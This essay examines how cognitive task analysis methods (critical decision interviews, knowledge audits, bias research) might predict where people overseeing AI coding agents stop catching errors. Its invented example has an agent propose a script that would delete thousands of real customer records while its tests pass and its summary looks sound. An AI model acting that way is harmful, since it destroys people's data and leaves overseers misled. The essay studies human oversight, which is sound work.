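# Cognitive task analysis as a way to predict, before deployment, where people overseeing AI agents will fail

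## What overseers of AI agents do, and how they fail

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for describing the cues, judgements, knowledge and attention that a task requires. Researchers developed it with firefighters, military commanders and nurses, whose skill is hard to observe. Overseeing AI agents is a newer kind of work, and the question is whether an analyst could use CTA to predict, before an organisation deploys an agent, at which points the people overseeing it will stop catching the agent's mistakes.

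An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, without instruction at each step. For example, a system that reads a bug report, searches the code, edits four files, runs the tests and reports back is an agent, but a program that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not. Software developers adopted agents early, and much of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. In a large 2025 survey, 31% of developers reported using agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a smaller follow-up survey from April 2026 in which 59% did.

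An overseer is a person whose job is to notice when an agent goes wrong and to correct or stop it. This is very often the same person who wants the task finished. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change what the system does, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. If one of these conditions fails, the result may be a breakdown, a point in the work where the overseer no longer reliably notices, understands or corrects errors. Missing a single bug does not count as a breakdown, since everyone does that occasionally.

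The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. A method for predicting oversight failures would have to fill roughly that gap.

### One session with a coding agent

A developer at an online shop wants customers to be able to download their past orders as a spreadsheet. This example is imaginary, but most of its details come from the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026).

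Before she types any request, she opens a file of standing instructions for the agent on how the code fits together and which libraries to avoid. She also adds the customer records to a deny list of things the agent may never delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues call setting limits beforehand *a priori control*. Developers differ a good deal in how much of it they do. One described the instruction file as the most important asset, while another mostly kept the default settings.

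Then she begins *co-planning* by asking the agent for a plan. It proposes two new classes (units of code) where she expected one, and when she asks why, it revises the plan to use one. She divides the job into small pieces that she can test separately, because a small piece leaves the agent fewer decisions to make without her. The agent keeps misunderstanding one piece, so she writes the crucial lines herself and has it build around them.

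While the agent searches, edits files and runs tests, a log of its actions scrolls past as the developer answers her email. Watching the agent as it works is called *real-time monitoring*, and the developers in the interviews did very little of it. They glanced at the log, and usually looked harder because of a crude sign, such as a run that had gone on too long. Correcting the agent partway through a run often failed. One developer found that it worked only to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

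The last part is *post hoc review*, which the developers talked about most. She opens the diff, a display that marks every line the agent added or removed, and goes through it file by file, starting with the parts that matter most. She looks at the test results. She finds a mistake, asks for a fix, and then has to reread the change, since the fix may have altered other places.

Those interviews date from the summer of 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Coding agents used to ask the person's permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August 2026 new sessions of its coding agent on several subscription plans have sent those commands to an automated check instead. The check lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones, and the program goes back to asking the person only after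 three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. So the developer now makes fewer small decisions and goes longer without making any, and more of the oversight probably falls on the plan and the final review. Anthropic also presents the change as a way to let agents run for hours. Barely watching may do little harm when the task is small, but it is riskier when the agent works for a whole afternoon.

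### Kinds of breakdown

Few of the ways such a session can go wrong are new. A working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on called them "old human factors wine in a new bottle" (human factors is the study of how people work with machines). The failures differ, though, and a fix for one can be useless for another or even make it worse.

Overload is a breakdown that occurs when the work demands more time, attention or memory than the overseer has. Agents write faster than people read. A developer who asks for three rounds of fixes and reviews each version properly reads the whole change four times. If that takes two hours and she has one, she will skim, however conscientious she is.

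Underload is the opposite condition: so little happens that attention drifts and people lose vigilance, the capacity to keep looking out for something rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on laboratory studies to say that even a highly motivated person can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. A developer following the log of an agent that has made no visible mistake all afternoon is in that position. Giving her something to do may not help. Bainbridge noted that a classic remedy in industrial plants was to make operators keep a written log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

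An observer can find it hard to tell which of these two has occurred. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that people show complacency, meaning they check an automated system too little, when they have manual tasks that compete with it for their attention. The developer who missed an error in the log while she answered her email may have had too much to do.

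Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An overseer can lose it even when rested and unhurried, because someone or something else did the work. One of the developers in the interviews wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, in code that an agent had written. It took quite a while because the developer first had to work out how the code was put together. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on how much autonomy to give coding agents, 12 named the erosion of their own understanding as a concern. Only subtle bugs that pass review worried more of them (13).

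Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does or suggests even when it is wrong, can affect people who are checking the system's work. Another developer compared the agent's edits with the agent's own description of them and, where the two matched, assumed the edits were correct. But an agent that has misunderstood the task can accurately describe a wrong edit, and comparing the two then won't reveal the mistake.

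Habitual approval differs from biased judgement because the overseer hardly judges at all, and clicks yes because the last fifty answers were yes. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% alone is weak evidence of habit, since most of the commands are harmless and an attentive overseer would also approve nearly all of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though people may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they found an error. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the permission requests, but they are consistent with its experiment on 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a plainly dangerous command.

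Finally, an overseer may lack the knowledge needed to judge. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Asking the developer to be more careful would have changed nothing, because they already had the time and made the effort.

In practice these causes overlap. People who have too much to read take shortcuts, and a common one is to believe the agent's summary, so overload shows up as automation bias. A count of missed errors does not show why the overseer missed them, and without knowing why, it is hard to predict whether the same person would miss them in a different job or with a different agent.

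### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why such failures are inherent in automated work is four decades old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

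Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching the controller, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also sounds when something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average to handle it.

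Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators. She also argued that if a computer has the job because it decides better and faster than a person, someone monitoring it cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

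Mitchell and colleagues apply all this to AI agents and also argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The evidence they cite for decline is early, and some of it is self-reported.

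Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to coding agents better than others. Bainbridge allowed that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically, and a coding agent is much easier to halt than an aircraft. An overseer has time to catch up with a proposed change to a program, but not with a command that deletes a live database. The point about decaying knowledge seems to apply in both cases. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Of the 21 people in the *Hedwig* survey, 20 had programmed for at least eight years, and 13 of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had done so for at least seven. The evidence on overseers of coding agents therefore comes mostly from people who learned to program before there were agents, and their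 successors may do worse.

### What there is to predict

An ordinary task analysis breaks a job into steps. For the session above, one step would be "read the diff". For that step, an analyst using CTA finds out what the developer looks at first, what she has to remember from the plan, what she must know about the rest of the program to see that a harmless-looking edit will break it, and what would make her suspicious of a test that passes. Analysts learn this by interviewing people who do the work, by observing them, or, where nobody does the work yet, by reasoning from scenarios. They usually produce a table or diagram showing the judgements each part of the job calls for and what makes them hard. To predict breakdowns, the analyst then compares these demands with what a person in that position will have.

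Such a prediction can aim at three levels, and it is worth keeping them apart.

- *Where* in the work does oversight fail? An answer might be that developers will miss errors in the second round of fixes, when they reread a change they believe they already know.
- *Under what conditions* does it fail there? Perhaps only late in a long session, or only when the code is in a language the developer does not know well.
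- *How often* does it fail? An answer here is a rate, say three missed errors in every ten.

Each level of prediction informs different decisions. A manager who knows where oversight fails can put a second reviewer at that point, and one who knows the conditions can limit the length of sessions or choose who reviews what. Whether the agent is safe enough to use will generally depend on the rate of failure. A method might do well at one level and be no use at the next. A method could also identify every point where oversight fails simply by marking every step as a danger, so a useful prediction must also identify where oversight will work.

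Researchers disagree about how much of this can be known in advance. Those in the tradition of naturalistic decision making, who study how experienced people decide in real settings, would start with the hardest incidents experienced overseers have faced. Researchers on heuristics and biases, who study systematic errors of judgement mostly by experiment, object that people cannot report errors they never noticed. They would plant errors and count how many overseers miss. Performance modellers hold that they can calculate overload before anyone starts work, given a good enough description of the task, including how long each part takes and how much attention it demands. Sceptics reply that a new system changes the work itself, and that nobody can analyse a job that does not exist yet, especially when nobody can list the agent's possible actions beforehand.

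## The naturalistic view: learn from experienced people's hardest incidents

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues at a small research company in Ohio began asking fire officers how they make decisions when they have almost no time. The US Army paid for the work, hoping it would help with decision aids for its commanders. In the textbook account, a person making a decision lists the options, scores each one and picks the highest. The researchers expected that someone with only seconds to act would cut the list to two. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it didn't go far enough.

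*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988; first reported in 1986) describes 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, collected from 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew from that what to do. They rarely felt that they had decided anything, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative, or ask what a foolish novice might have done, to establish that there had been a choice.

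One captain had led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on the flames at the back. The water had little effect, and the room was extremely hot but oddly quiet for such a hot fire. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards part of the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The captain put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues attributed it to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a house fire.

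Similarly, an overseer of an AI agent has to notice that a process no longer fits the usual pattern before anything has visibly broken. Researchers in naturalistic decision making (NDM) would therefore ask people who can do this about the times when it was hardest.

These researchers study experts' failures as well as their successes, and a military failure did much to bring them together. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In 1989 about 30 researchers met in Dayton, Ohio, to look for similarities in how firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and highway engineers made decisions. The tradition's name and its founding book, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993),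 came from that meeting. Klein and Kahneman, a leading sceptic about expert intuition, give this history in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and his colleagues called their account of the fire officers the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps.

1. The commander takes in the cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke, along with the goals of the moment and some idea of what is causing what.
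2. Together these match a prototype, a general pattern that the commander has built up from many earlier cases.
3. The prototype brings expectations about what should happen next. It also brings a queue of possible actions, with the most typical one first.
4. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and otherwise moves on to the next action in the queue.

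When an expectation fails, the commander goes back and asks whether the prototype was the right one.

At a highway overpass, one officer went through the fourth step several times in less than a minute, considering each option in turn without comparing it to another. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he realized that turning her over to put it on would endanger both her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. He ordered his crew to use it because it fastens from behind.

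But the belt is sized for a firefighter in a thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell. Fortunately, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. The model describes how experienced people quickly find an action that is probably good enough. It does not imply that they find the best one or notice what they have overlooked.

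For oversight, the expectations in the third step probably matter more than the actions. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Getting water onto the heart of a fire is standard practice, but it takes skill to know what success looks like and how long to wait for it. A developer who reviews an agent's work needs similar expectations, such as how many files a small fix should touch.

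Such expectations are only as good as the experience behind them. One fire in the study began when an oil tank ruptured at a pumping station, and the local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they called in consultants who had fought fires of that size. Until then, the commander said, "our heads were like stone". It isn't obvious whether somebody who has programmed for twenty years but supervised agents for three months is more like the officer at the plastics factory or the chiefs at the pumping station.

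### The critical decision method

If experts act on recognition, asking them in general terms how they do their job is not much use. When the interviewers asked fire officers how long a decision had taken, many answered that they had just done it automatically, from experience. The group's solution was the critical decision method. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, a short description on his website, defines it as a retrospective interview about actual, non-routine events that require expert decisions. An interview takes up to two hours and goes over the same incident several times. Laura Militello joined Klein's company in 1991 and has developed such interviews for more than thirty years. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026), she argues that experts can describe accurately and in detail things they normally struggle to put into words,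 provided the questions stay with an event they lived through.

The interviewer first helps the person choose an incident, usually a fairly recent, difficult one in which experience made a difference. Klein and his colleagues looked for high risk, unusual methods and mistakes, and noted in their interview guide that errors of judgement can be particularly informative. The person then tells the whole story, and Sieck specifies in *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?* that nobody should interrupt. The fireground researchers found that this first telling made officers see the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator, and so cooperate better.

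People recount events out of order, so in the second sweep the interviewer and interviewee build a timeline. They put the events in order, estimate the time between them, and mark each point where the interviewee's understanding changed or they could have acted differently. Typical questions are "What did you know by then, and how did you know it?" and "How long was it before you gave the order?"

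In the third sweep, the interviewer deepens the account by returning to each marked point and asking what the person was seeing and hearing, what they were trying to achieve, how confident they were in the information, whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one, and what experience they needed to make that decision. The fireground interviewers avoided asking a bare "why?" because it tends to make people speculate about their motives instead of recalling what was in front of them.

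In the last sweep, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. What would a less experienced officer have done here? Where is a mistake most likely? What if the smoke had turned white after all? This may be the most valuable sweep for predicting breakdowns, because it covers failures that could have happened but didn't.

Hard cases are worth studying even though most of an overseer's day is routine. Earlier research on interviews of this kind had generally found that people report non-routine events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. Skill is also harder to see in routine work, because a novice who follows the procedure will do as well as an expert for as long as the procedure fits. Militello therefore favours designing systems around "difficult decisions and unexpected situations rather than routine operations". She also criticises the main alternative, laboratory experiments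 on decisions. She argues that these tend to give university students carefully defined tasks, and that researchers who relied on them had little to offer people who must act on vague goals with incomplete information and no time.

Klein and his colleagues, who founded the method, wrote that introspection gives no direct access to mental processes, and they offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for their model. They did not formally check whether two analysts would code the same account the same way, a gap that Robert Hoffman and others in the tradition later tried to fill.

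### What the nurses could not say

The strongest demonstration of what these interviews can draw out comes from neonatal intensive care, where some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. In a study published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses how they knew, and at first they could not explain it. When the researchers took them through specific incidents, a range of cues and patterns emerged. Kahneman and Klein report that some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. These opposite signs are hard to explain if the nurses were only repeating general textbooks.

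Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, did much the same for necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborn babies, and again drew out knowledge that was missing from the nursing texts of the time. A review of nursing research, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, adds that nurses follow patterns of early and ambiguous signs over time, rather than using single cues in isolation, and constantly compare the patient's present state with the previous one.

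An analyst could predict from this that a nurse who has just come on shift would be more likely to miss an infection in her first hour with a baby than in her fifth, because she has no earlier state to compare with. The same reasoning applies to a developer who ignores an agent's run and looks only at the result. It would also explain why Bainbridge's plant operators came in early.

The nurses study shows that experienced people have knowledge they have never written down, and that an interviewer can draw out some of it. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge is accurate. When nurses at a second hospital recognise the same cues, that shows the knowledge is shared, but comparing the cues with the babies' eventual test results would check their accuracy more directly.

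### A shorter version

The full interview is difficult to conduct, and in the 1990s the Navy wanted a method its course designers could use without training in psychology. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presents three shorter interviews that a beginner could learn in a workshop of about six hours.

The *task diagram* takes twenty minutes or less. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking, so the interviewer knows which to ask about in detail. A developer who supervises a coding agent might list writing the request, checking the plan, watching the run and reviewing the change, and say that checking the plan and reviewing the change are the difficult steps.

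In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer asks for several short examples instead of one long incident, each illustrating a different aspect of expertise. The interviewer might ask about a time when the expert noticed something that others missed, when something that should have happened didn't, or when the expert could tell how a situation had arisen and where it was going. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues the expert used and why a novice would find this hard. One set of questions concerns misleading equipment. Militello and colleagues explain that novices "usually believe whatever the equipment tells them", while experts know that it can mislead. This is a fair description of automation bias, but it also assumes that experience reduces the bias. According to Militello's 2026 account, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, have since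 adapted the audit for people who work with highly automated systems.

The *simulation interview* replaces the remembered incident with a scenario, which can be as simple as a description on paper. At each turn in the scenario, the expert says what they would do, what they think is happening, which cues they are using and what mistake an inexperienced person would make. Several people can work through the same scenario, so the analyst can compare experts with one another and with novices. The method seems well suited to studying oversight of AI agents, because few people have many incidents to recall, but an organisation testing an agent will soon have recordings of runs that went wrong, which could serve as scenarios.

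The analyst then sorts the results into what Militello and her colleagues call a cognitive demands table. One row from their interviews with firefighters is about finding victims in a burning building. This is difficult because the fire and the firefighter's own breathing equipment are noisy. The common error is to mistake one's own breathing for a victim's. To avoid this, experienced firefighters stop with their partner, hold their breath and listen.

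That row is specific enough to count as a prediction of who will make which mistake, and it includes a remedy. However, the table's designers meant it for planning courses. Experts fill in the column of common errors with what they believe novices do, and they can do this without having watched a novice.

### An invented interview

*A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports that researchers have used the critical decision method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex computer systems. The interview below is invented to show how the method might work for someone who oversees an agent.

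A senior engineer at an online shop asked an agent to clean up the customer database, in which some people appeared twice. The agent wrote a script to find records with the same email address, keep the newest and delete the rest, and she nearly approved it.

When the interviewer asked for a time when an agent's mistake had almost got past her, she first described a change that took the website down for an hour. The interviewer passed over it because an automatic alarm had caught the problem and her judgement had played no part. She then described the clean-up script in about two minutes. She said the change looked fine but something felt off, so she checked, and it would have been a disaster.

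Together they built the timeline:

- 16:05. She sends the request.
- 16:12. The agent presents its plan, which is to match records by email address. She approves it in less than a minute.
- 16:30. The agent reports that it has written twelve lines of code, that all the tests pass, and that a trial run found 6,200 duplicates without deleting anything.
- 16:33. She reads the code, finds nothing wrong and moves to approve it.
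- 16:35. She stops, and starts looking through the records herself.
- 16:50. She finds that almost 6,000 of them have the same email address. The company also has a physical shop, and when a customer there gives no address, the staff type in a standard placeholder. The script would have treated thousands of strangers as one person and deleted all but one of them, along with their order histories.

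In her own account, she described only one decision, at 16:35. The timeline showed that the mistake was already in the plan she had approved at 16:12. She had not thought of that approval as a decision, much as the fire officers had not thought of their own choices as decisions.

In the third sweep the interviewer asked what she had been looking at when she stopped, and she said it was the figure of 6,200. She had seen it five minutes earlier and taken it as a sign that the script was working. When the interviewer asked what figure she would have expected, she said a few hundred at most. Years before, she had spent a month answering customers' emails, and about two people a week had complained of having a double account. The cue was on the screen for anyone to read, but only someone with that kind of background would have recognized what it meant.

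Finally, the interviewer asked her what would have happened if the facts had been different. She said she would have approved the script if the trial run had found 400 duplicates. A colleague who had joined this year, she said, would have checked the code against the plan and found, correctly, that they matched. She wasn't sure she would have looked at the number of duplicates if this had been her tenth approval of the afternoon.

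An analyst might summarise the interview like this:

| Judgement | Cues | Why it is hard | Likely error | Predicted breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan's rule for "duplicate" fit real customers? | The matching rule; knowledge of how shop staff enter records | The rule sounds sensible, and the exception is nowhere in the code | Approving the plan because it reads well | At plan approval, when the overseer has never worked with the records |
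| Is the number of deletions plausible? | The trial run's count, set against a rough expectation | The overseer needs an expectation before seeing the count | Taking a large number as a sign of thorough work | At final review, for newer staff; for everyone when a wrong count happens to look normal |
| Do the passing tests tell us anything about the live data? | What the test records contain | The tests pass whether or not the script is safe | Treating a pass as proof | Wherever the damage depends on data that the tests lack |
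| Can we undo this? | Deletion from a live database; time of the last backup | The approval button looks the same as for a harmless edit | Giving it the usual two minutes | Late in a long series of safe approvals |

The table shows where oversight is likely to fail and under what conditions, but not how often. Its first row suggests that overseers will catch a plan they dislike more readily than an agreeable plan with a false assumption in it. This is not obvious in advance, because users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission requests, which might suggest that people are most alert when approving plans. A real analysis would need several engineers, since one person's near miss may be a fluke.

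### From "experts find this hard" to "overseers will fail here"

The last column of that table is an addition. Militello and her colleagues' sample table has the difficult element, the reasons for the difficulty, the common errors and the experts' cues and strategies, and it stops there. To get from those to a predicted breakdown, the analyst has to argue that because experienced people find a judgement hard and rely on certain cues to make it, overseers will fail at that point when they lack the cues. The argument has at least five premises:

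1. The interviewees really are good at the judgement.
2. What they remember is roughly what guided them at the time.
3. What is hard for an expert will defeat an ordinary overseer, at least under poor conditions.
4. The work after deployment will resemble the work in the incidents.
5. The incidents people can recall include the kinds of error that matter.

Interviewees may be less skilled at the judgement than their years of service suggest. Naturalistic researchers most often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Militello describes a project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati in which her team interviewed 14 doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and built simulated cases from what they said. Eighteen doctors then worked through three sepsis cases each and recognised the condition in only 19 of the 54 simulations. The odds of recognising it were 2.6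 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with a large advantage or with none. If expertise is this hard to demonstrate among hospital doctors, it will be harder to demonstrate among people who oversee agents, because none of them has decades of experience doing it.

When a judgement is difficult for experts because it requires particular knowledge, it seems fairly safe to predict that ordinary overseers will fail at it. If a senior engineer noticed the placeholder problem only because she had once answered customers' emails, a colleague without that experience will probably miss it. But experts may never mention a step they find easy, even if newcomers constantly fail at it. Interviewers ask what a less experienced person would do partly to catch such cases. A bigger limitation is that people also fail at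 tasks nobody finds difficult, such as watching a log for six uneventful hours or reading a tenth change properly after approving nine safe ones. A table of difficult judgements is therefore likely to be better at predicting failures caused by missing knowledge or misplaced trust in the agent than those caused by boredom or too much work.

When a system is the first of its kind, future work may not resemble past work, so Militello combines interviews about remembered incidents with other methods meant for work that does not exist yet. This is less of a problem when a new coding agent replaces last year's, though the new version may make different mistakes.

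The premise that people can recall the errors that matter seems the most doubtful of the five. The engineer could tell her story because she caught the mistake. If the count had been 400, she would have approved the script and had nothing to report until customers began to complain. The officer at the overpass learned that he had overlooked the rope only because the belt slipped. Naturalistic researchers can partly answer this objection by also asking about mistakes that came to light later, or by running the simulation interview with a scenario that contains an error the analyst knows about and the engineer doesn't. With such a scenario, the analyst is already testing what the engineer notices and depends much less on what she remembers.

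## The heuristics-and-biases view: people cannot report their own errors, so test them

Researchers on heuristics and biases (HB) would begin with that kind of scenario and might skip the interview. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is the systematic error that follows when the shortcut doesn't suit the problem. HB researchers accept that shortcuts usually work, but they claim that people, including experienced professionals, often can't tell by introspection when a shortcut has failed.

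### Clinicians against formulas

This scepticism started with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe one in which counsellors forecast the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus other test results, an eight-page form about the student's life, an earlier interviewer's notes and their own interview. They did about as well as the formula for female students and worse for male students. Meehl had counted one study in his review in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics were faulty. With that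 result corrected to a tie, the formulas were at least as accurate as the professionals in every study.

By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had pooled 136 such studies, most from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas were more accurate in 63, professionals were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The eight studies had nothing obvious in common, though Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where human judgement excelled. Experience made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formulas. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used.

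Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed one way that a formula can be more accurate than an expert with less information. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had each used personality test profiles to judge how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that person's judgements. These weights formed a crude imitation of the psychologist, built without using the true diagnoses. He then compared both with the diagnoses, and 86% of the imitations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

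The arithmetic behind this is fairly simple. Accuracy here means the correlation with the true diagnosis, and

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of the model × *R* + *N*

where *R* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of them, and *N* is whatever the judge gets right that a weighted sum of test scores can't express. On average the models' accuracy was 0.31 and *R* was 0.77, which gives 0.24. The psychologists' subtler insights added back about 0.04, so they ended at 0.28. The rest of their departures from their own models was noise. Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, and so give different answers to the same case on different days, while a formula does not.

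The gain was small, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked even better (0.35), presumably because much of the noise cancelled out. But inconsistency matters when predicting oversight from incidents, because an engineer who stops a bad script one afternoon might approve the same script on another. We can't tell from her account of the incident how often she would have caught it.

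These studies suggest that a professional's experience and confidence are weak indicators of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that overseers of AI agents must be poor judges. Kahneman and Klein point out that formulas do better than people when the available cues are only weakly related to the outcome, and that the studies contain no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. An agent's bad edit may leave a strong cue that an overseer could find by looking.

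Kahneman learned this about himself in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict his performance. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

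### What an interview can recover

An analyst who relies on interviews needs people to know, at least roughly, what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that they often don't. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

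They also retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

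Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Such explanations are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, so the engineer who said that a count of 6,200 duplicates made her stop was probably right. But if she approved something because the agent's summary was well written, or because she had reached the end of a long queue, she would be less likely to say so.

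Naturalistic researchers reply that a good interviewer asks people what they saw and did, not what caused it, and the analyst infers the rest. This works well for the neonatal nurses, who named signs they could hardly have taken from a textbook. Moreover, the people in the stocking study weren't doing a job they knew. Psychologists have also disputed the general conclusion. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats the debate between Nisbett and Wilson and two other psychologists, Ericsson and Simon, as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become.

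However, the analyst's inference also depends on a theory of what influences people, and that theory may be no better than the interviewee's. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this problem in their own work. They deliberately chose influences they thought people would misjudge, and learned only by running the experiments that most of the things they expected to sway people had no effect.

Memory is a further difficulty, since an interviewee already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it. Both can distort an interview about a near miss. Now that the engineer knows the script would have deleted thousands of real customers, she may remember more unease than she felt, and may think her quick approval of the plan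 more careless than it was. If the script had happened to be harmless, she might describe the same approval as efficient.

People can overwrite a memory in this way without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. In a study closer to oversight, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When they described their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for the naturalistic reply, because the pilots were wrong about what they had seen, which is what the interviewer asks about.

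Interviewers try to limit this problem by building a timeline. With AI agents they can do better, because the session usually leaves a record, which Klein's interviewers did not have for a burning house. An analyst can check that the figure of 6,200 was on the screen at 16:30 and that the engineer approved the plan in under a minute. The engineer still has to say what she noticed or expected, but the record would reveal a cue that she had invented.

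Asking overseers where they feel unsure is not a reliable way to find the points where they will fail, because according to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition and a faulty one feel the same. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, and people are too confident when the evidence is both weak and redundant. An agent's output can easily be evidence of this kind, since its plan, edits, summary and tests may all follow from the same misreading of the request. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Such a developer could sincerely tell an interviewer that approving the plan and the code is the easy part of the job.

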